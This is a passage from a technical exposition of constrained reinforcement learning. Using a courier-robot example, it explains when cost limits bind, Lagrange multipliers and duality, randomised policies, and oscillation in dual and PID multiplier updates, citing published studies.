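A nearly optimal feasible policy therefore has a cost close to the limit. A courier robot within 0.1 of the best reward has at most $0.1/0.2=0.5$ units of slack, so its cost is at least 24.5. When the price is low, the inequality allows a policy to stay well below the limit while giving up very little reward.

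### How large can the price be?

A multiplier is useful only if it is finite and not absurdly large. The usual guarantee is Slater's condition, which requires a strictly feasible policy, one with a cost of at most $d-\xi$ for some $\xi>0$. Call this policy $\bar\pi$. Ding and colleagues obtain the bound

$$0\;\le\;\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The value $D(\lambda^*)=J_r(\pi^*)$ is at least the score of $\bar\pi$ at multiplier $\lambda^*$. That score is at least $J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi$, because $\bar\pi$ leaves at least $\xi$ units of the budget unused and gains $\lambda^*$ for each. Therefore $\lambda^*\le (J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi))/\xi$. If $\lambda^*$ were above this bound, $\bar\pi$ would outscore the optimal policy by leaving budget unused.

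For the courier robot, the slow route has a slack of 15 and earns 3 less than the optimum, so the bound is $3/15=0.2$, which equals the true shadow price. Other strictly feasible policies can give looser bounds. If the robot could also stay in the depot, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the bound from that policy would be $7/25=0.28$. A cruder bound requires only the size of the slack. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) gives this bound as $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ and uses it to set the upper limit on $\lambda$ in its learning algorithm.

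Ding and colleagues consider Slater's condition mild in practice, because a designer usually knows some policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. For the courier robot, the condition fails only when the limit equals the lowest possible cost. With a limit of exactly 10, the slow route is the only feasible policy, and every price of 0.2 or more satisfies the KKT conditions. A price of 1,000 is therefore as valid as a price of 0.2, but it is no better a measure of how much reward the next unit of budget would add.

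The boundary theorem does not need Slater's condition (strict feasibility), because the exchange argument requires only a feasible policy. Strong duality in the finite case does not need it either. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) shows the same for a class of problems with long-run average rewards, where strong duality needs only feasibility and Slater's condition is used to bound the multiplier. Infinite problems depend more on the condition. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) finds no duality gap even without it, but relies on it to show that a multiplier exists. A multiplier can fail to exist if, for instance, the best reward grows like the square root of the amount by which the budget exceeds the minimum feasible cost, because the reward curve is then vertical at that minimum and no finite multiplier can match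 its slope.

Slater's condition also limits how much reward is lost to a safety margin. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) study agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They impose a slightly stricter constraint than the real one so that estimation errors do not cause a violation. If some policy has ample slack, this margin reduces reward only a little. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can guarantee zero violation without Slater's condition.

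### Why the best policy usually randomises

The courier robot reaches the limit by tossing a coin, and such randomization is typical. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their expected costs form a finite list. For the courier robot, the list is 10 and 40. A limit $d$ set for safety reasons will rarely be on the list. But when the constraint is binding, the optimal policy must cost exactly $d$, so no deterministic stationary policy can be optimal unless $d$ is on the list.

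An optimal policy needs little randomisation. This follows from counting the unknowns and equations in the linear program. The program has one unknown for how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and one more for the slack. It has one flow equation for each state, plus one equation that sets cost plus slack equal to $d$. By a standard theorem, some optimal solution has no more positive unknowns than equations, so with $|S|$ states it has at most $|S|+1$ positive unknowns.

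If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive entry, which uses $|S|$ of the $|S|+1$ positive entries allowed. The remaining entry can go either to the slack or to a second action in one state. If it goes to the slack, the policy is deterministic and leaves some budget unspent. If the constraint is binding, the slack is zero, so the policy can use the entry to randomise between two actions in one state and act deterministically everywhere else. For $I$ constraints, Chen and colleagues give a limit of $|S|+I$ positive entries.

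Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied the problem with one limit on the long-run average cost. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* later proved the corresponding result for several limits.

In *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019) give a theorem about estimation errors that assumes the optimal policy is unique and no deterministic policy meets the limit exactly. Under these assumptions, either the constraint is not binding and the optimal policy is deterministic, or the optimal policy randomises in only one state, between two actions. They call a policy that randomises in only one state a "split" policy.

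By stationarity, both actions in the randomising state must have the same value once the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is subtracted for each unit of cost, so the agent loses nothing by randomising between them. The budget then determines the exact probabilities, as it did for the courier robot.

The boundary theorem does not require randomisation, however. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) shows that when no single state ever has a positive probability, as when the state includes a continuous measurement, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same expected totals. Intuitively, the state can supply the randomness. Suppose that the courier robot reads the exact temperature each morning, and that temperature has no effect on the market. It can go fast whenever the reading is below the median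 and slow otherwise. This rule is deterministic, and its expected cost is still 25.

### Does the result hold for neural networks?

Deep reinforcement learning searches only among the policies that a given neural network can represent. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the network can match the best reward that any feasible policy earns. Every parameter setting that attains this reward then represents an optimal policy of the full problem, so its cost is exactly $d$. If the network cannot reach this reward, the theorem does not guarantee that its best policy spends the whole budget.

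The common softmax policy turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so it never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. With a separate score for every state and action, it can approach any stationary policy, as Ding and colleagues note, but it cannot equal one that is deterministic in some states. An optimal policy is usually deterministic in all states but one, so a softmax policy can usually only come close to it. The inequality for nearly optimal policies still applies. If a feasible softmax policy comes within 0.01 of the best reward and $\lambda^*$ is 0.2, its slack is at most 0.05.

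How closely a network has to imitate the optimal policy depends on the discount factor. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for any policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. They show that the two policies' occupancy measures then differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. At $\gamma=0.99$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 permits a difference of up to 0.1, because small deviations in behaviour change which states the agent reaches later. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the value of the dual problem restricted to such a family approaches the best permitted reward.

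In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the policy had to act identically across blocks of neighbouring cells, the duality gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful route. Strong duality can fail for restricted policies, and complementary slackness then cannot be derived from it.

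A network can also stop at a local optimum that leaves part of the budget unspent. At a local optimum, under suitable regularity conditions, the gradient of reward with respect to the network's parameters equals $\lambda$ times the gradient of cost. If the policy is strictly inside the limit, $\lambda$ is zero, so the reward gradient is also zero and no small change in the parameters raises reward to first order. Such points can exist even when much better feasible policies do, because the problem is not convex in the parameters. For the same reason, the KKT conditions no longer guarantee a global optimum, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that a point satisfying them may even be a saddle point. Whether training reaches the boundary depends on the learning algorithm.

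The form of the network's output can matter more than its size. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature are not universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Suppose the courier robot's network outputs a steering angle with a narrow spread around its mean, and a wall separates the two routes. The network can always steer into the market or always steer around it, but it cannot do each half of the time, because any average of the two angles points at the wall. Its best permitted policy is to take the slow route every day, which leaves 15 units of the budget unspent.

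## When does the constraint stay slack?

A robot that must choose one steering angle leaves budget unspent because its network cannot express the policy that would spend it. Slack can also remain because the limit is generous, another limit binds first, the limit applies to each individual episode, or training stopped too early. The cause matters because leaving budget unspent under a generous limit does not reduce reward, whereas a courier robot stuck on the slow route at a limit of 25 earns 4 when it could earn 7.

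### A limit too generous to matter

Raise the courier robot's limit to 45. Always going fast costs 40 and earns 10, which no policy can beat, so the robot leaves 5 units unspent because there is nothing to buy with them. By complementary slackness the multiplier $\lambda^*$ must be 0. The dual function shows the same thing. For any price up to 0.2 the fast route scores best, and

$$D(\lambda)=10-40\lambda+45\lambda=10+5\lambda,$$

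which is lowest at $\lambda=0$. The slope of 5 is the slack.

When several policies tie for the highest reward, the amount of slack is arbitrary because the objective does not depend on cost. If a second road also earned 10 but cost 30, every mixture of the two roads would be optimal at a limit of 45, with slack anywhere from 5 to 15.

A slack constraint also makes the best attainable reward easier to estimate from data. Zhu and colleagues show that when the constraint isn't binding, small errors in the estimated rewards, costs and transition probabilities leave the optimal policy feasible, so with enough data the error in the estimated reward behaves as it would without a limit. When the constraint is binding, errors in the estimated cost also shift the estimated mixing probability, which adds further noise to the reward estimate. If the robot estimates the fast route's cost as 38 instead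 of 40, its estimate of the best reward stays at 10 under a limit of 45. Under a limit of 25, it calculates that it can go fast with probability $15/28$, and its estimate rises from 7 to about 7.2.

### The knife-edge at 40

At a limit of exactly 40, the constraint is active but not binding, and any $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 satisfies the KKT conditions. At 39 the robot goes fast 29 days in 30 and earns 9.8, and $\lambda$ must be 0.2. At 41 it always goes fast, and $\lambda$ must be 0. The range at 40 arises because the best reward $v(d)$ rises with slope 0.2 up to that limit and is flat beyond it.

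A limit chosen for safety reasons would be at such a corner only by coincidence. It is more likely to be near one if the designer first trains an agent without constraints and bases the limit on the costs that agent incurred, as in the earlier control experiments that Roy and colleagues mention. A small change in the limit may then determine whether the constraint binds.

### When the robot cannot randomise

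A designer may want the robot to do the same thing every day, perhaps so that pedestrians know what to expect. Then only two policies remain. At a limit of 25 the robot must take the slow route, which leaves 15 units unused. Removing the limit would raise its reward from 4 to 10, so the constraint is binding but not active. The exchange argument fails because the mixture that would use up the budget is no longer allowed.

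Strong duality also fails. At any price, some deterministic route scores at least as well as every mixture, so banning mixtures doesn't change the dual function, and its minimum is still 7. The best permitted reward, however, is now 4. The gap of 3 equals the price of 0.2 times the 15 units of slack, a product that complementary slackness requires to be zero. No price satisfies all the optimality conditions, because below 0.2 stationarity selects the fast route, which is infeasible, and at 0.2 or above the product is positive.

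| Limit | Best cost and reward, mixing allowed | Price $\lambda^*$ | Best cost and reward, deterministic | Deterministic slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16, 5.2 | 0.2 | 10, 4 | 6 |
| 25 | 25, 7 | 0.2 | 10, 4 | 15 |
| 39 | 39, 9.8 | 0.2 | 10, 4 | 29 |
| 40 | 40, 10 | 0 to 0.2 | 40, 10 | 0 |
| 45 | 40, 10 | 0 | 40, 10 | 5 |

The deterministic robot gains nothing from the 24 units between 16 and 40, then gains 6 all at once.

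This kind of slack shrinks when an episode contains many small decisions. With two deliveries per episode and a limit of 50, the robot can go fast on the first and slow on the second, which costs exactly 50 without a coin toss. With three deliveries and a limit of 75, it can make one fast trip and two slow ones, for a total cost of 60. This leaves 15 units unused, as before, but they are now a fifth of the budget instead of three fifths.

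Choosing which decisions to spend the budget on is similar to the knapsack problem. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one limit, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. With two or more limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Linear programming can efficiently find optimal randomised policies under average limits. McMahan's own algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of limits and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets them, but its cost may exceed each limit by a small chosen amount $\epsilon$. A deterministic policy found this way may therefore lack the slack that the exact solution would have.

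### Several limits, only some of them binding

With several costs, each limit has its own multiplier and complementary slackness condition. If the courier robot also has a noise cost of 8 units on the fast route and 2 on the slow one, its expected noise is $2+6p$. A noise limit of 4 allows $p=1/3$ at most. At $p=1/3$, its expected reward is 6 and its expected pedestrian cost is 20, which leaves 5 of the 25 units unused. The pedestrian multiplier is therefore 0, and the noise multiplier is 1, the reward gained per extra unit of noise allowed.

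The pedestrian limit is slack here only because of the noise limit. If the town raises the noise limit to 6, that limit would let the robot go fast two days in three, but the pedestrian limit allows only one day in two. The pedestrian budget is then spent and the noise budget has 1 unit left. A designer who tests each limit separately would miss that one can be slack when both apply, since either one binds when it is the only limit.

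At a noise limit of 5, each constraint caps $p$ at $1/2$. Both are active, but neither is binding, because if either were removed, the other would still cap $p$ at $1/2$. The multipliers aren't unique, since any non-negative pair with $30\lambda_{\text{ped}}+6\lambda_{\text{noise}}=6$ satisfies the KKT conditions, including pairs in which one multiplier is zero. A constraint can therefore have a zero multiplier even when its budget has no slack.

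Reducing one cost can also increase another. Suppose the slow route is longer and uses 5 units of battery, the fast route uses 2, and the battery limit is 4. The robot must then take the fast route at least one day in three. At the optimum of $p=1/2$ it uses 3.5 units on average, so the battery limit is slack. Tightening that limit to 3 would require $p\ge 2/3$, which violates the pedestrian limit, so no policy would be feasible.

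### A limit that holds in every episode

A limit on average cost lets some episodes exceed the budget if others offset them. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter rule under which the running total of cost can't exceed the budget at any step. Their example is a car's fuel, since a car needs enough fuel on every trip, not just on average. Because no episode can exceed the budget under this rule, the average cost is below the budget unless every episode costs exactly that much.

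Suppose the courier's fast route, through the market, costs 0 on one day in five and 50 on the other four, which keeps its mean at 40, and the slow route always costs 10. The robot learns which kind of day it is only on the way, so under a limit of 25 in every episode it must always take the slow route, at an average cost of 10. With a camera feed from the market, it can take the fast route on the days when that costs 0. This raises its reward to 5.2 and lowers its average cost to 8, which leaves more slack.

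The best reward can also jump when the limit changes slightly, as McMahan and Zhu prove in general. In this example, a limit of 50 per episode lets the robot always go fast and earn a reward of 10, at an average cost of 40. At a limit of 49 it has to go slow, and without the camera it earns 4.

A robot can also earn more by tracking its running cost. With two deliveries per episode, a total limit of 60 and no camera, the robot goes fast on the first delivery. If that cost 0, it can go fast again, since the total can't pass 50. If it cost 50, the robot must go slow, which brings the total to 60. This earns 15.2 on average at an average cost of 56. A robot that doesn't track the running total can guarantee the limit only by making at most one fast trip, for a reward of 14. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without such memory can be arbitrarily bad under this kind of limit. They add the running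 total to the state and permit only actions whose worst possible cost still fits within the limit. They also prove that randomisation brings no gain here, unlike under an average limit.

McMahan and Zhu prove that lowering the average limit to keep bad episodes under the real one can produce an arbitrarily suboptimal policy. For the two deliveries, a memoryless robot with an average budget above 50 must sometimes go fast twice and risk a total of 100. Cutting the budget to 50 gives at most 14, and only if the robot makes exactly one fast trip in every episode, which the average limit doesn't require.

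*Sauté RL* (2022), which also adds safety information to the state, shows how much average cost goes unspent in a deep-learning setting. On a simulated driving task called Car Goal, the unconstrained agent had a mean cost of 19.88 per episode. Three methods that target the average had means of 13.72 to 16.75, but their costs reached about 50 or more in the worst tenth of episodes. Sauté's mean was 0.22 and its 99th percentile was 0, which implies that the few episodes with any cost averaged at least 22, so the agent was not strictly safe in every episode. The task scores were close, at 2.81 for Sauté and 2.91 for each of the other three, with standard deviations of about 0.5. These figures come from the training runs, not a separate test.

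When the limit is zero, average and per-episode limits are equivalent. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that essentially every episode costs zero, and slack is impossible. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for zero limits wherever any cost means catastrophe. They object that a positive threshold such as 25 confuses the problem specification with an algorithm setting.

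### Training that stops inside the limit

The robot with the steering angle can leave budget unused if we add a third route, an alley that earns 6 and costs 22, and separate the routes with walls. If the robot starts training near the slow route, turning the wheel slightly makes it hit a wall and lose reward. It therefore stays on the slow route with 15 units unused, even though the alley is feasible and earns more, and the same network could learn to take it. The slow route looks locally optimal because the reward gradient is zero, the cost is under the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier is zero.

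The zero-duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues doesn't rule this out. It assumes bounded rewards, a policy with strict slack, and the full set of policies, including mixtures. It compares the best permitted reward with the lowest value of the dual function, which takes an exact maximum over policies at every value of the multiplier $\lambda$. A robot stuck on the slow route in effect replaces the dual function with $4-10\lambda+25\lambda=4+15\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=0$, so its multiplier drops to zero and stays there.

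The shortfall has two parts. The robot could earn 7 if it could choose mixtures freely. With a single steering angle, the best permitted reward is 6, from the alley, so restricting the network loses 1 unit of reward and creates a duality gap of 1. The remaining 2 are lost to the local optimum. Better exploration could recover those 2, but a Lagrangian method might still not settle on the alley, because no multiplier makes the alley the best route. At a multiplier of 0.2, for example, the alley scores 1.6 and the other two routes score 2.

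The known convergence guarantees for such methods are local. Wagner and colleagues note that RCPO, an early algorithm that adjusts the multiplier slowly while the policy learns, converges to a locally optimal feasible policy under additional assumptions, for example that every local optimum is feasible. They also construct a small problem in which Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep every update feasible, gets stuck. One action in the first state leads to a second state, which offers an unsafe choice and a safe, rewarding one. The best policy goes to the second state and chooses safely. CPO starts from a policy that sometimes chooses unsafely there, so going there carries some risk, and its updates never raise the probability of doing so. If that probability starts at one half, the agent ends up with at most half of the best reward. The cost limit in this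 example is zero, so the agent loses reward without leaving any budget unspent, but the example still shows that an algorithm can become feasible and then stop well short of the best feasible policy.

### Telling the cases apart

The simplest test is to train once without the constraint and compare the resulting cost with the limit. If the agent found the best policy and its cost is under the limit, the constraint isn't binding. But in the town with walls, an unconstrained robot that starts near the slow route also stays there, at a cost of 10, and a designer would wrongly conclude that a limit of 25 isn't binding. Runs from several starting points would expose this mistake if one of them reached the market. Ties can make a constraint look binding when it isn't, because an unconstrained agent may exceed the limit even though an equally good policy stays within it. Adding a very small penalty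 on cost should lead the agent to the lower-cost policy.

The multiplier during constrained training is a second sign of whether the constraint is slack. The usual update raises it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so with lasting slack it should fall to zero. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), which trains an agent to match riders with drivers, shows a multiplier that starts near zero, rises while the policy violates a service-quality limit, and then stays in a narrow band above zero as the violation rate settles near the tolerance. This is one representative run, but it matches what is expected of an active constraint with a positive multiplier.

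A multiplier can take many updates to fall to zero. With a step size of 0.01 and a slack of 0.01, each update lowers it by 0.0001, so it needs 10,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0. A multiplier of zero also doesn't show whether the limit is generous or the policy has reached a local optimum. With a deterministic courier, the multiplier would instead hover around 0.2 while the cost switches between 10 and 40, because the courier goes fast when the multiplier is below 0.2, which raises it, and slow when it is above 0.2, which lowers it.

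The most informative test is to change the limit and train again. If the cost changes with the limit, the constraint is active. If loosening the limit changes neither cost nor reward, the extra budget doesn't help the agent, at least over that range. If the cost stays constant and then jumps as the limit changes, that suggests the agent has only a few policies to choose from.

### How restrictive are the limits people use?

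Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between reward and cost in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* in the March 2026 revision. They used eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four involve steering a robot past hazards, and four involve running under a speed limit. For each task they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each multiplier, and averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training. Plotting reward against cost gives an estimate of $v(d)$, and the slope of the curve at a given limit measures how restrictive that limit is.

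The slope of reward against allowed cost varied widely within some tasks. When a robot had to circle in a confined area, reward fell steeply as the allowed cost dropped below about 20, but raising it above 20 added little reward. In a button-pressing task the slope was roughly constant. For a one-legged hopping robot the curve was steep below 25, flatter from 25 to about 300, and steep again above that.

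The hopper's measured curve can't be the true optimum, because the best attainable reward is a concave function of the cost limit. A curve that flattens and then steepens must lie below the optimum somewhere in the middle. Either the agents trained at those limits fell short, or noise distorted the average. Spoor and colleagues saw small reversals in reward on the same task and suspected that smoothing across high-variance runs caused them.

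They also trained agents at specific limits, comparing a fixed multiplier picked from the curve with two rules that adjust it automatically. On the hopper task, the standard gradient rule produced a reward of about 1,683 and a cost of 25 at a limit of 25. At a limit of 400, the cost rose to 358 but the average reward was still about 1,683. A fixed multiplier reached a higher average reward at the looser limit, about 1,980, but it exceeded the limit and its results varied widely between runs, so it is unclear how much reward the agents could gain from the larger budget.

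For a four-legged robot called Ant, raising the limit from 25 to 400 lowered the average reward from 3,387 to 2,727 under one automatic rule and from 3,332 to 2,204 under the other. The best attainable reward can't fall when the limit rises, because every policy that was feasible before still is. The runs at 400 must therefore have missed much better policies. They left an average of 77 and 23 units of the budget unused, but this is weak evidence that the limit was higher than the best policy needs.

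The fixed multipliers left much more slack at the tight limit. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, their average costs were between 0.5 and 6.3. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing of the estimated curve. Another possible reason is that a fixed multiplier, as in the courier robot example, selects one route or the other and rarely a mixture whose average cost equals the limit.

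The smallest multiplier in the sweep was 0.1, so there was no unconstrained agent and the curves don't show where a limit stops binding. All the main experiments used one learning algorithm, PPO. Preliminary runs with another, SAC, gave curves of a different shape, so part of the measured restrictiveness comes from the algorithm. Testing this thoroughly also takes a lot of compute, at about 23 processor-core-hours per run and 2,480 runs in total.

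Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or more limits, with at least one on a steep part of the curve and one on a flat part. They suggest 20 and 150 for the circling task, 50 and 150 for the buttons task, and 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper. The common default of 25 is close to the bend in the circling curve but below both limits suggested for buttons, so the same limit requires quite different sacrifices in different tasks.

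## Why do learning algorithms settle at the limit?

The boundary theorem describes the best policy, but deep agents often fall far short of it. Spoor and colleagues' Ant robot earned less reward at a cost limit of 400 than at 25, yet under one of the two automatic rules its cost averaged 377 at the higher limit. Its cost ended near the limit because the training rule responds to the gap between cost and limit, regardless of the reward.

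### The dual update

A Lagrangian method trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each batch of episodes it adjusts the multiplier with the dual update,

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_k-d)\bigr),$$

where $\hat J_k$ is the estimated expected cost of the $k$-th policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The update is a step downhill on the dual function $D(\lambda)$, whose slope at a given price is $d-J_c$ for the policy that scores best at that price.

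Suppose that $\lambda$ never reaches zero during $K$ updates, so the maximum has no effect. Each update then changes $\lambda$ by exactly $\eta(\hat J_k-d)$. Adding up all $K$ changes cancels every intermediate value of $\lambda$ and leaves $\lambda_K-\lambda_0=\eta\sum_k(\hat J_k-d)$. Dividing by $\eta K$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\hat J_k-d=\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as training continues, so the average estimated cost approaches the limit. The derivation does not depend on the reward or on any policy being optimal. Because the result applies to estimated cost, a biased estimate shifts the true average away from the limit.

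The multiplier $\lambda$ stays bounded if the policy responds to it. The dual function is convex and slopes upward above the largest optimal multiplier, so the best-scoring policy at such a multiplier has a cost below $d$, and the next update lowers $\lambda$. This feedback fails if the policy cannot reduce its cost far enough. With a limit of 5, the courier robot exceeds the budget by at least 5 on either route, so $\lambda$ grows by at least $5\eta$ at every update and the average cost never comes down to the limit.

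When $\lambda$ does reach zero, the identity becomes an inequality. Taking the maximum can only raise $\lambda$, so the average excess is at most $(\lambda_K-\lambda_0)/(\eta K)$. The dual update still keeps the average cost from staying above the limit, but it doesn't stop the cost from staying below. Only the pursuit of reward pushes the cost up from there, so the robot stuck at a local optimum on the slow route could leave 15 units unspent indefinitely.

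### The average meets the limit, but single policies may not

For example, suppose the courier robot's limit is 25 and $\lambda$ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01. Suppose also that the robot takes whichever route scores better at the current $\lambda$ and that its cost estimates are exact.

| Update | $\lambda$ before the update | Route | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 40 | 40 |
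| 2 | 0.15 | fast | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | slow | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.15 | fast | 40 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | slow | 10 | 28 |
| 6 | 0.15 | fast | 40 | 30 |

From here the robot alternates forever. After 100 updates the average cost is 25.3, which matches the identity, because $\lambda$ is then 0.30 and $0.30/(0.01\times100)=0.3$. Each individual policy costs either 15 more or 15 less than the limit of 25.

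Holding $\lambda$ steady at 0.2 would not fix this, because the two routes tie at that value and the robot has no reason to take the fast one half of the time. The alternation in the table produces the right mix because $\lambda$ rises after each fast trip and falls after each slow one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for long-run averages. The agent always follows a policy that scores best at the current multipliers, while the dual update keeps adjusting them. If some policy is strictly feasible, the per-step quantities are bounded and the estimates are unbiased, the agent's whole run satisfies the constraints with probability one. Its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best permitted, where $B$ bounds how far the constrained quantity can be from its limit at any step. If each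 of the courier's trips always cost its mean, $B$ would be 15, and the theorem would allow a shortfall of 1.125 at a step size of 0.01. The alternating robot does better, since its average reward tends to the optimum, 7.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any single policy during learning is good, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one cannot stop the updates and claim that the current policy is near-optimal. In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Under the best policy, the agent chooses with equal probability between the two moves available at each step, so it spends a third of its time in each place.

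No pair of multipliers makes that policy the only optimal one. Suppose that each step at the base is worth 1 and each step in a region is worth that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base every other step, so it spends half of its time in the regions instead of the required two thirds. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent moves to the more valuable region and stays there. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

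Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training the agent learns how to act at every value of $\lambda$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After deployment the dual update continues, and the agent acts on the current value. A courier robot built this way would reproduce the sequence in the table, alternating between the market and the detour. An easier alternative is to store the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. The expected cost is then the average of the stored policies' costs. Deploying only the last policy gives a cost of 40 or 10, depending on when training ended.

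### The multiplier as a controller

A neural-network policy usually takes small gradient steps and does not leap from one route to the other. It can then pass through the right mix on its way, but it may not stop there. Let the courier robot adjust its probability $p$ of going fast by gradient steps of size $a$. An increase in $p$ raises reward at a rate of 6 and cost at a rate of 30, so in continuous time

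$$\dot p=a\,(6-30\lambda),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,(30p-15).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-900\,a\eta\,\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The robot swings back and forth around $p=1/2$ for as long as training lasts, and its cost swings around 25. The multiplier rises fastest when the cost is highest, and peaks a quarter of a cycle later, as the cost falls back through the limit. By then $\lambda$ is well above 0.2, so the cost keeps falling.

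Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this behaviour with control theory. A controller adjusts an input to hold a measured quantity at a target. In constrained training, the input is $\lambda$, and the target is the limit on the cost. The dual update makes $\lambda$ a running sum of past errors (the cost minus the limit), which engineers call integral control. An integral controller stops adjusting only when the error is zero, so it settles with the cost exactly at the limit. Because it reacts to accumulated errors, it reacts late, and it oscillates if poorly tuned.

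Their experiments on the DoggoButton1 task show the effect in a deep agent. A simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints must press buttons in a Safety Gym arena full of hazards, in episodes of 1,000 steps. With the ordinary dual update and a step size of 0.01, cost and reward both oscillated during training at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In a run at a limit of 200, the cost and multiplier curves were a quarter-cycle apart. The oscillation is thus a property of the update, and it appeared as overshoot or slow settling in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

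To damp the swings, they added a proportional term, which makes $\lambda$ respond to the current error as well as to the sum. For the courier robot, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $-900\,a\beta\,\dot p$ to the spring equation, and this acts as friction. On DoggoButton1, a strength of 1 damped the swings at all four limits. A third term, the derivative, raises $\lambda$ when cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit. In a run at a limit of 200, it removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. Control engineers call the combination PID control.

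Raising the step size of the ordinary update also shrinks the oscillations. On another task, with a limit of 50, larger steps made them shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the agent earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute this loss to large swings in $\lambda$. With a step size of 0.1 on DoggoButton1, the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the agent had little chance to learn steadily about reward.

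The integral term causes the oscillation, but it is still needed to bring the cost to the limit. If the courier's multiplier were purely proportional, $\lambda=K_P\,(J_c-25)$, it could equal 0.2 only if the cost exceeded the limit by $0.2/K_P$. At $K_P=0.1$, the robot would settle at a cost of 27. The integral term sums past errors, so $\lambda$ can stay at 0.2 when the current error is zero.

It also makes some overspending during training unavoidable when $\lambda$ starts too low. An update raises $\lambda$ only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and by $\eta$ times the excess. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to $\lambda^*$ therefore takes at least $\lambda^*/\eta$ units of excess cost, summed over updates. For the courier robot, that is $0.2/0.01=20$ units. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise $\lambda^*$ to 2 and the unavoidable excess to 200, even though the task would be the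 same.

Stooke and colleagues tested this sensitivity on a simple navigation task with a cost limit of 25, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The learning curves differed as if the experimenters had divided the controller's settings by the same factor. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the three sets of curves became nearly identical.

The multiplier needed to enforce the limit can also change during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With the dual update, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Running made leaving the safe area more rewarding, so the multiplier needed to keep the ant within the limit rose faster than the update could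 follow, and the cost spiked.

### Newer controllers

Several methods from 2026 keep the multiplier but try to remove its delay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that forcing a large initial violation to zero at once produces abrupt changes in $\lambda$ and further overshoot. They replace the fixed setpoint with a moving one that starts at the agent's current cost and glides to $d$. If the courier robot starts at a cost of 40 that is neither rising nor falling, the target at time $t$ is

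$$r(t)=25+15\,(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t},$$

where $\omega$ sets the speed. The target is about 36 at $\omega t=1$, 28 at $\omega t=3$ and 25.6 at $\omega t=5$. The schedule deliberately tolerates violations early in training in exchange for fewer swings later.

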